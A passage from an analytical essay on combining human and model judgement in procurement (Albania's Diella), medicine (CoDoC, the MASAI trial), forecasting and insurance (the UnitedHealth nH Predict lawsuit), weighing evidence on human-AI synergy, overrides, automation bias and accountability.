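Diella has done much less than was announced, and it probably did not award contracts during its first year. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement under which UNOPS, a United Nations agency, would give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical support.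 In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her as saying that the use of AI in public procurement would begin that autumn. Her statements are hard to reconcile with Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, a 2026 article in a Czech weekly, which says that Diella already assesses public contracts, but the minister is in a better position to know than a foreign magazine.

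By mid-November 2026, Diella had presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported. Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join it and focus on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* describes Diella's role as overseeing and administering procedures, which is well short of awarding every tender. Fourteen months after the appointment, no one had published a comparison of prices, competition or quality with and without the system, so Diella provides no evidence yet about whether removing human discretion works.

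The AI system would not remove all discretion even if it worked as Rama first described. Somebody still decides what the state needs to buy, writes the specification and sets the weights. An official who wants a friend to win can ask for a machine with an unusual feature that only the friend sells, and the software will correctly choose the only bid that qualifies. After the award, an official can accept poor work or agree to expensive changes. People also choose the AI system's instructions and can alter them.

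When the government first announced Diella, it gave no details of how people would supervise the system or protect it from manipulation. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. The investigation doesn't establish guilt or show that anyone has tampered with the system. But if a government takes away purchasing officers' discretion because it doesn't trust them, it needs some reason to trust the people who control the software.

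Rama now says that anyone with concerns will be able to check Diella's process manually, which would let losing bidders examine every page. For this to be useful, they would need to see the specification and how it was drawn up, the model's version and instructions, and the reasons for each score. Someone would also need the authority to overturn the award if a bidder found a mistake.

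## How should human and model judgement be combined?

The Dutch researchers in the previous section got their best predictions by combining a formula with the average expert. Experiments that pair people with AI have mostly gone less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task.

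People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread that lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring. But they did an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over people alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both people alone and AI alone "synergy". Without synergy, an organisation that cares only about the measured result would do better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

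In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. This comparison shows augmentation, since the assistant helped the physicians. It does not show synergy, which would also require physicians using the assistant to outperform the assistant alone.

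Whether combining human and AI judgement improved results depended mostly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment with several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

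In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference. Human-AI combinations did worst when people chose between fixed options, as doctors and buyers often do. They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although the average gain could have been due to chance.

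Most of the AI in those experiments is now outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That loss looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap.

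Results were better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing tasks this way as a hypothesis to test, because those studies may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A data science competition gave a more favourable result. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, compared 29 teams, which could use any AI tools, with AI systems working alone on prediction problems from fields such as insurance and banking. The best entries came from people working with AI, while three autonomous coding tools ranked 9th to 11th. But the teams had ten days and the tools only ten minutes per problem, and the organisers designed the data to reward knowledge of each industry. People clearly added something under those conditions,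 but the tools might have done better with more time.

The averages may also understate how well people perform with a model they have used for years. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, though the evidence is tentative. Judges and buyers often lack such feedback too, so an organisation that records outcomes and shows them to its staff might do better than these experiments suggest.

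Most of the experiments let each person decide, case by case, how much weight to give the AI's advice. An organisation can decide part of this in advance.

### Averaging by a fixed formula

In a mechanical combination, a fixed formula merges the human and model judgements, and nobody adjusts the result afterwards. Suppose the buyer at the pump factory and a model each forecast how many days late a delivery will be. Let $s_m$ be the typical size of the model's errors, $s_h$ the typical size of the buyer's, and $r$ the correlation between them, which is high if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the model's forecast gets weight $w$ and the buyer's gets the rest, the combined forecast has an average squared error of

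$$w^2s_m^2+(1-w)^2s_h^2+2w(1-w)\,r\,s_ms_h.$$

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

$$w=\frac{s_h^2-r\,s_ms_h}{s_m^2+s_h^2-2r\,s_ms_h}.$$

Bates and Granger introduced this method in 1969, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for any number of forecasts. The method assumes that neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low, and that the size of their errors stays the same over time.

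Suppose the model is typically wrong by one day and the buyer by two. If their errors are unrelated ($r = 0$), the model should get a weight of 0.8. When the model predicts a delay of ten days and the buyer predicts five, the combined forecast is nine. Its typical error is about 0.89 days, so the buyer improves on the model even though she is only half as accurate. But if the correlation is 0.5, the model's weight rises to 1 and her forecast adds nothing, because too many of her errors are also the model's.

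The less accurate forecaster can help in this way only if $r$ is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is one half here. Above that point, the formula gives the buyer a negative weight, which means moving the forecast away from hers. This is risky because it requires a precise estimate of the correlation.

People can easily underestimate how correlated human and model judgements are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that the two may agree because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A buyer who reads the model's forecast before making her own adds another source of correlation, so she should write hers down first.

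Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested combinations of model and manager in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either alone. It explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. They also examined a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally.

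Giving the buyer's and the model's forecasts equal weight would be a mistake in the example. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, the average is typically wrong by 1.12 days, which is worse than the model alone. If she were typically wrong by only 1.2 days, the average would typically be wrong by 0.78 days, making it more accurate than either forecast alone. Equal weights therefore suit forecasters of similar accuracy.

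Someone has to estimate the optimal weights from past errors, and a short record gives poor estimates. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weighting schemes, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". A factory with records of only ten deliveries has little reason to prefer an estimated weight of 0.83 to a round number. Mechanical combination works best for predictions that an organisation makes often and in the same form, and can check later.

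Averaging also dilutes what only one person knows. Suppose past deliveries lead both the model and the buyer to expect a ten-day delay, but the buyer has heard that the foundry has installed a second furnace, which should save four days. She predicts six days, and the average is eight, which reflects only half of the expected saving. Palley and Satopää (2023) describe this as a general problem when several people base their estimates partly on the same information. The simple average gives too much weight to shared information and too little to private information.

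Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using human judgement to separate cases that a model cannot distinguish. This applies the idea behind the audit for expertise to making predictions. Suppose a model gave 100 past patients a 20% risk of a blood clot, and 20 of them had one. Doctors had been worried about 30 of the 100, and 12 of those 30 had a clot, compared with 8 of the other 70. For the next patient with a score of 20%, a hospital could use a risk of 40% if the doctor is worried and about 11% if not. The doctor doesn't have to decide how much that worry should count, because the hospital can work it out from past records.

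### Asking experts for what only they know

Another approach is to collect the expert's private information before the model makes its final prediction. Companies usually ask experts for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, recommends instead asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that the expert has but the algorithm doesn't use.

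Suppose a model forecasts that a pump factory will need 1,000 castings next month, but the buyer knows about an order for another 200 that nobody has entered yet. To forecast the total herself, she has to estimate normal demand from the sales history and add the new order. If her typical error is 100 on the first part and 30 on the second, it is about 104 on the total. The software could subtract its own 1,000 from her total to isolate what she knows, but the result would still contain both errors. If she estimates only how much to add for facts outside the model's data, her typical error is 30.

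Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this question gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and that the advantage grows the less consistently people handle the data the algorithm already has. The wording makes no difference for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these results. The Dutch experiments give little reason to expect experienced buyers to be more consistent than students, though buyers would gain less from the question if they were.

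The question also counters a common habit, if *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* is right. The paper hypothesises that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. A doctor who always gave the formula a weight of 70% would put the chance of a cinema visit at 63% for the man with the broken leg. On ordinary days, she would move good predictions towards her own noisier ones. Her judgement should get a weight close to zero in most cases and close to one in a few.

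To answer Ibrahim's question, an expert has to know which facts the model uses. *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?* (Legerstee, Franses and Paap, 2011) cites a survey in which managers said they considered recent sales when adjusting forecasts, although they knew the model already included them. A manager who adds 50 units because last month was busy may be counting that month twice. The form should therefore list the model's inputs next to the question. It doesn't have to show the model's forecast, so the expert can answer before seeing it.

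A company can sometimes use private knowledge that nobody has put into words. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, considers a retail chain that wants to improve the range of products in one of its shops. The sales records are too limited to show what local customers would buy from a different range. But the manager chose the past ranges after years of watching those customers, so the best of those ranges was probably close to the best possible.

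Suppose that range earned $21 per customer. Some theories of what customers want would fit the sales records but imply that another range could have earned $40. If the manager is competent, head office can treat those theories as unlikely. Sturt's method gives head office several new ranges, with the lowest revenue each could bring under different assumptions about how good the manager's choices were. Head office can then pick a range that does well if the manager was nearly right and not too badly if she wasn't. It must still make a judgement about the manager, who may have been trying to win market share instead of revenue. Sturt has illustrated the method only with stylised examples.

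Asking experts for private information makes most sense when they occasionally learn something important that is too rare or too new to have its own field in the data. If the same kind of fact recurs often, the organisation should add a field for it.

### Letting the model decide who decides

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the model. In its simplest form, the rule uses the model's score $z$ for a case, such as its estimate of the chance that a scan shows cancer. Let $m(z)$ be the share of past cases with that score in which the model was right, and $h(z)$ the share in which the clinicians were right. The case goes to a clinician if

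$$h(z)>m(z).$$

Suppose that for scans with scores near 0.05, the model was right 99% of the time and radiologists 97%, while for scans with scores near 0.5, the model was right 60% of the time and radiologists 80%. The rule leaves the first group to the model and sends the second to a radiologist. Because it compares their accuracy at each score rather than overall, a clinician who is less accurate on average can still improve the results.

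*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, CoDoC, that can be added to an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. To train it, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are each right at each score. It smooths these estimates because the training data may include few cancers. The British training set had 243 cancers in 12,169 cases.

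CoDoC also treats missed cancers and false alarms separately. Most women screened don't have cancer, so a rule that counted every error equally would mostly reflect false alarms. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer, which is the same value judgement as setting a cutoff.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with the AI alone and with two versions of CoDoC that sent uncertain cases to the double readers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

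| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI was worse than the double readers on both measures, but combining it with the readers could give better results than the readers alone. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth. The clinicians' workload fell by 66%.

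Deferring to clinicians helps only if the AI's score shows when they are likely to do better. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh with five commercial systems that detect signs of tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have made a significant difference. A hospital should therefore check its own system and clinicians before adopting such a rule.

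These tests used old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The readers had worked through ordinary lists in which nearly every scan was normal. With CoDoC, they would see mainly the difficult scans, and old records can't show whether this would make them more careful or more tired. A later system for grading liver scarring from CT scans reduced the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92% in tests. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early scarring, which is the kind of difference that makes deferral useful.

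The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two readers and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

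The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check that AI was not much worse, and the results met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives two earlier results from the trial, a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work and a 29% increase in cancers found at screening.

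MASAI used AI to determine how much human attention each scan received, but it was more cautious than CoDoC because at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of help with detection. But it shows that a hospital can, in practice, save a large amount of expert time without finding fewer cancers.

Deferral based on the model's score would not have helped the pianist, whose objection was about values. A hospital needs a second rule that requires a conversation with any patient whose preferences could change the choice. For the cancer drug, that means at least every patient whose risk is between the accountant's threshold of about 3% and the pianist's of about 27%. Deferral also can't catch a bidder's bankruptcy if the model has no information about it. It works best for large numbers of similar cases with a clear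 right answer, such as scans. Reviewing bids whose AI scores are unstable is a less proven form of deferral.

### Overrides with a written reason

An organisation can also accept the model's recommendation by default and let people override it for a stated reason. Much of the evidence comes from sales forecasting, because managers often adjust a computer's forecasts and can soon compare both versions with actual sales. In a 2009 study of four companies by Robert Fildes and colleagues, described by Legerstee and colleagues, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average in three of the companies. Managers raised forecasts more often than they lowered them, and the raised forecasts tended to be too high.

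Forecasts of the whole economy show a similar pattern. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared adjusted forecasts with the same models' unadjusted ones and found that the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some important exceptions. But in later studies of managers' sales forecasts, Franses and Legerstee found that the model alone was often more accurate.

One reason for the mixed results is that many "adjustments" are not really corrections to the model. Legerstee and colleagues describe the relation between the two forecasts as

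$$EF=\alpha+\beta\,MF+I,$$

where $EF$ is the expert's forecast, $MF$ is the model's, and $I$ is the expert's intuition about the particular case. Someone who trusts the model and changes it only for special reasons has an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1. Earlier research on sales managers found an average $\beta$ of about 0.4, so when the model's forecast rose by 100 units, the manager's rose by only about 40. In one survey, half of the managers who replied said they didn't rely on the model's forecast at all.

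An $\alpha$ above zero means that the expert tends to add something to every forecast. Legerstee and colleagues suggest that some managers do this because they would rather have too much stock than run out. That preference may be sensible, but it is a value, not a prediction. If the manager adds 10% for safety and the warehouse then adds its own reserve, the company holds two reserves against the same risk. An override form should therefore have separate boxes for "sales will be higher" and "running out would be costly".

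Overrides may help more in some situations than in others. In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment in which a retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. This makes sense if a growing product's past sales are a poor guide to its future sales and a merchant knows why people have started to buy it. A retailer could allow overrides for new products and require a stronger reason for established ones.

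The case for written reasons is largely an inference from these results. A colleague can check a reason such as "the customer has cancelled", but not "this feels too low". Written reasons also let the organisation sort past overrides by type and stop allowing the types that do harm. Some evidence suggests that making overrides harder need not prevent good ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a child welfare hotline whose workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a risk score. The workers were still less likely to follow the score when a fault had made it wrong.

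Limited overrides suit decisions where broken-leg cases are possible but rare, and where the organisation can correct, or at least notice, a wrong override. It can use the earlier break-even calculation to set the limit. For example, a buyer whose reasons for overriding the formula are good only one time in ten does more harm than good, unless the formula is poor.

### Why good advice goes wrong

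Automation bias, the tendency to accept a model's output without enough checking, weakens any arrangement in which a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

People can also give a model too little weight. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't consistently help. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although its prediction and their view were both based partly on the same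 image.

The weighting formula shows why the second mistake matters. A radiologist who is 70% sure of a diagnosis and sees that the AI also gives it a 70% probability may feel much more certain. That would be justified if the two had relied on different evidence, but if both reacted to the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds very little. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

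Explanations may not help people judge when the AI is right. In Lane and colleagues' field experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposed health innovations. Some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and others also saw a written rationale. The rationale made screeners follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. It affected experts as much as everyone else.

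The rationale was persuasive, but it did not describe how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict, and when the criterion is subjective, a screener has few facts to check that reason against. The persuasiveness of such reasons may also explain why *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will improve the result, even if the person understands nothing new. But when the AI is wrong about whether a supplier is "innovative", a persuasive explanation makes the person more likely to accept the error.

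Some experts are hardly influenced by a score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions season. They built two models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed widely.

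Lee and colleagues find this reassuring, because an applicant's future didn't depend on an arbitrary choice between models. But the officers may have paid little attention to the score, which would protect applicants from a bad score but also make a good one useless. The models had learned from past admissions decisions, so they mostly predicted what the officers would do anyway. The officers also had the essays and recommendation letters, which the score did not cover. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers chose well.

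These failures suggest keeping the human and model judgements separate until both are recorded. The person should contribute something specific, and someone should be able to check later whether it helped.

### A procedure for the pianist

The model gives the pianist the probability of each outcome, and she decides how much each one matters to her. The software shows no recommendation at first because it has no information about her preferences.

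The doctor then sees the facts behind the estimates, but not the estimates themselves, and says whether anything missing from the list makes each outcome more or less likely for this patient, and by how much. For the accountant, she might enter the tingling in his feet and raise his chance of numbness from 10% to 30%. His expected loss with the drug would rise from 15 points to 17, which is still below the 20 points without it. He should refuse the drug only if his chance of numbness exceeded 60%, so her 30% doesn't have to be exactly right.

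Before the appointment, the pianist uses a decision aid that describes a recurrence and life with numb fingers, and writes in her own words what worries her. With the doctor, she then rates numb fingers at about 80 points, where a recurrence counts as 100. She isn't sure of the number, so the software calculates her treatment threshold for everything from 65 to 95, which gives a range of about 22% to 32%. Her risk of 20% is below that range, so refusing the drug fits her values even if the 80 is only a guess.

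The doctor tells the pianist this and asks whether it sounds right. If she is unhappy with the answer, she and the doctor look for an outcome the calculation omitted or a weight that doesn't reflect what she meant. For example, she may have been thinking only of concerts and not of the pupils she could still teach. She can change any weight and see how the result changes, and the choice remains hers whatever the calculation shows.

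The clinic records the model's estimates, the doctor's changes, the pianist's weights and her decision. If her risk later rises to 30%, the doctor can see from the record that it falls inside her range and reopen the conversation. Over many patients, the clinic can check whether about 20 in 100 of those not taking the drug, with an estimated risk of 20%, had a recurrence, and whether the doctors' changes made the estimates better or worse. A year after the decision, it can ask each patient whether she would make the same choice again.

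### A procedure for the foundry

The buyer's procedure has to begin before she sees any bids, because the weights can decide the winner.

1. The purchasing team names each soft factor, describes what would count as evidence for it, and fixes its weight. It also decides how to treat a bidder with no record at the factory.
2. The model checks that each bid meets the minimum requirements and collects the relevant evidence. A fixed formula scores price, defects and punctuality.
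3. Three buyers score the soft factors separately. They don't see the formula's scores, the running total or one another's marks, and they write down the evidence for each mark.
4. The software averages the buyers' marks and adds them to the total with the agreed weight.
5. The team may override the result only for a decisive fact that the scores don't cover, such as a bankruptcy. One person writes down the reason and what they expect to happen, and a second person checks the fact.
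6. The factory logs the result of every purchase, including emergencies, and reviews the log once a year.

idw's *Accountable AI* (2026) describes a framework from researchers at Constructor University that divides the work in a similar way. A language model interprets the purchase request and the suppliers' evidence and explains the results, explicit rules do the analysis, and people oversee the main stages. This avoids asking a language model for a total score, which may change from one run to the next.

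In the pump factory's case, the formula gives the new bidder 94 points and the foundry 91. The one soft factor is help in an emergency. All three buyers give the foundry 100 for its two weekends of extra work. After phoning the new bidder's other customers, they give it 50, 60 and 70, an average of 60. If the soft factor has a weight of 10%, the foundry wins by 91.9 to 90.6. At 5%, it loses by 91.5 to 92.3. The winner changes at a weight of about 7%, so a buyer who could set the weight after seeing the other scores could decide which supplier wins.

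The team can set the weight by comparing the earlier estimate of the yearly value of the foundry's promise with the saving from the new bidder. It should also check that the new procedure leaves the foundry enough chance of renewal to give it a reason to keep that promise. Otherwise, the 100 points for past help will go to a foundry that is about to stop helping.

The log should record the model's original choice as well as the final one. If the buyers' marks for emergency help don't predict which suppliers help, the team should give those marks less weight or find better evidence. With only one casting contract a year, the team would need decades to find this out, so the factory should pool the results from all its suppliers. It could also give the losing bidder a small part of the order, perhaps a tenth, to get some evidence of how that supplier performs.

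## Should a person decide even where a model would choose as well?

So far, the case for involving a person has rested mostly on results, since a doctor may notice an unrecorded fact, find out what a patient wants or catch a model's mistake. But a hypothetical clinic could have software that asks every patient about her values, reads her whole record and chooses treatments exactly as well as a good doctor would. If a doctor should still make the decisions there, it must be for some reason other than accuracy.

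EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. They also ask whether AI alone will overtake physicians who use AI, and answer "quite possibly", at least in some parts of health care, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

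If they are right, a rule that a doctor must decide has a downside. Suppose software alone chooses well for 92 patients in 100, and software with a reviewing doctor for 90. Under the rule, two fewer patients in every hundred get a good decision, and its defenders have to explain what patients get in return. If both figures are 92, the rule only takes up the doctor's time, but it still needs a justification.

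### Owning a decision

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. Rodman also co-wrote the o1 study described earlier. The two accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases, but argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. They add that real patients often differ from those in clinical trials, so departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

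Parsons and Rodman call this role accountability. They think it is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. They argue that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with no stake in it. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

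The argument shows that someone should answer for a treatment decision, but not that the same person must make it. An implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock a failing heart, and no doctor approves the shock. If the device fires wrongly, the patient can still demand an explanation or compensation from the cardiologist who set it, the hospital or the manufacturer. A hospital could accept the same responsibility for treatment software. It would need to explain the software's decisions, compensate patients for harm, and be able to change the software or switch it off.

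Having a stake can also distort a decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a *BMJ* article, describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and she is open to blame if the tool turns out to be right. If she agrees with the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy, but nobody is likely to blame her for it. Her stake in the outcome gives her a reason to do what is safest for herself.

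Parsons and Rodman's argument about reasoning is stronger. A patient who asks why she received one treatment and not another wants the reasons in her own case. A hospital that relied on software could explain how the system works in general and show her a written rationale, but the rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Doctors also invent reasons afterwards, but a patient can question a doctor who thought about her case and find out whether the reasons are sound. Many patients would want that chance even if it didn't improve their treatment.

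Organisations have more freedom to let a model decide when they bear the consequences themselves. If the owners of the pump factory let software choose the castings, they lose money when it chooses badly. Patients and policyholders live with the results of a system that somebody else selected, so their views about it matter.

### What survey answers can justify

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed 5,330 American adults and, separately, 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports the results, which came out in November. Of the adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

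| Share of adults comfortable if | Reviewing scans | Choosing medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides and a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI decides with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

These adults cared little whether the AI or the doctor decided first, as long as a doctor could step in. Vaidya (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*.

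Although 56% of patients were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, only 36% of surveyed clinicians thought that most of their patients would be. Thompson describes this as a gap of 20 percentage points, but subtracting a share of clinicians from a share of patients doesn't show how far a typical clinician's estimate was from 56%. The figures do show that nearly two-thirds of clinicians did not expect a majority of their patients to be comfortable with such decisions.

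How comfortable people say they are also depends heavily on the question. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Gallup's mention of an override probably reassured people, since it would be odd to prefer an AI that decides to a doctor who uses one. Answers can also change over time. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports that 42% of adults in January 2026 were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

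These results give a hospital some reason to offer AI decisions with a doctor's override, since many patients would accept them. They don't show that the override improves care, because respondents described their feelings without seeing any outcomes. The 56% who were comfortable also cannot consent for everyone else. Their comfort depended on the doctor's override, and a hospital would not meet that condition if its doctors approved every recommendation without reading it.

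People seem particularly wary of AI in insurance. In Pew's survey, almost half of respondents did not want an AI model to decide whether to accept a claim.

### How a predicted stay can become a denial

Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members get their cover from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. When a patient needs rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, the insurer decides how long to pay for it.

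The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, concerns a model called nH Predict. The model compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

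An estimate can turn into a denial of coverage without anyone intending to let a computer decide. Suppose a model predicts a 20-day stay for a woman with a broken hip because similar patients stayed 20 days on average, though some went home after 12 days and others needed 30. A care coordinator uses the prediction to plan her discharge. If his manager judges him by how closely his patients' stays match the predictions, he has a reason to treat day 20 as a limit. The insurer then tells the woman that her coverage is ending, although she lives alone and can't yet climb her stairs.

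According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the model, had a target like this in 2023. Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days or risk discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to the average of many patients, staff would have to offset an extra week for one patient with shorter stays for others. If the woman goes home on day 20 because her coverage has ended, her record will make the prediction look accurate.

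The lawsuit's best-known claim is that the model has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of denials reversed on appeal, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 denials never re-examined. The true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures are better evidence that almost no denials were re-examined than that 90% of them were wrong.

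UnitedHealthcare rejects the whole account. It says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff and families plan the patient's care (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so a court can consider whether they did.

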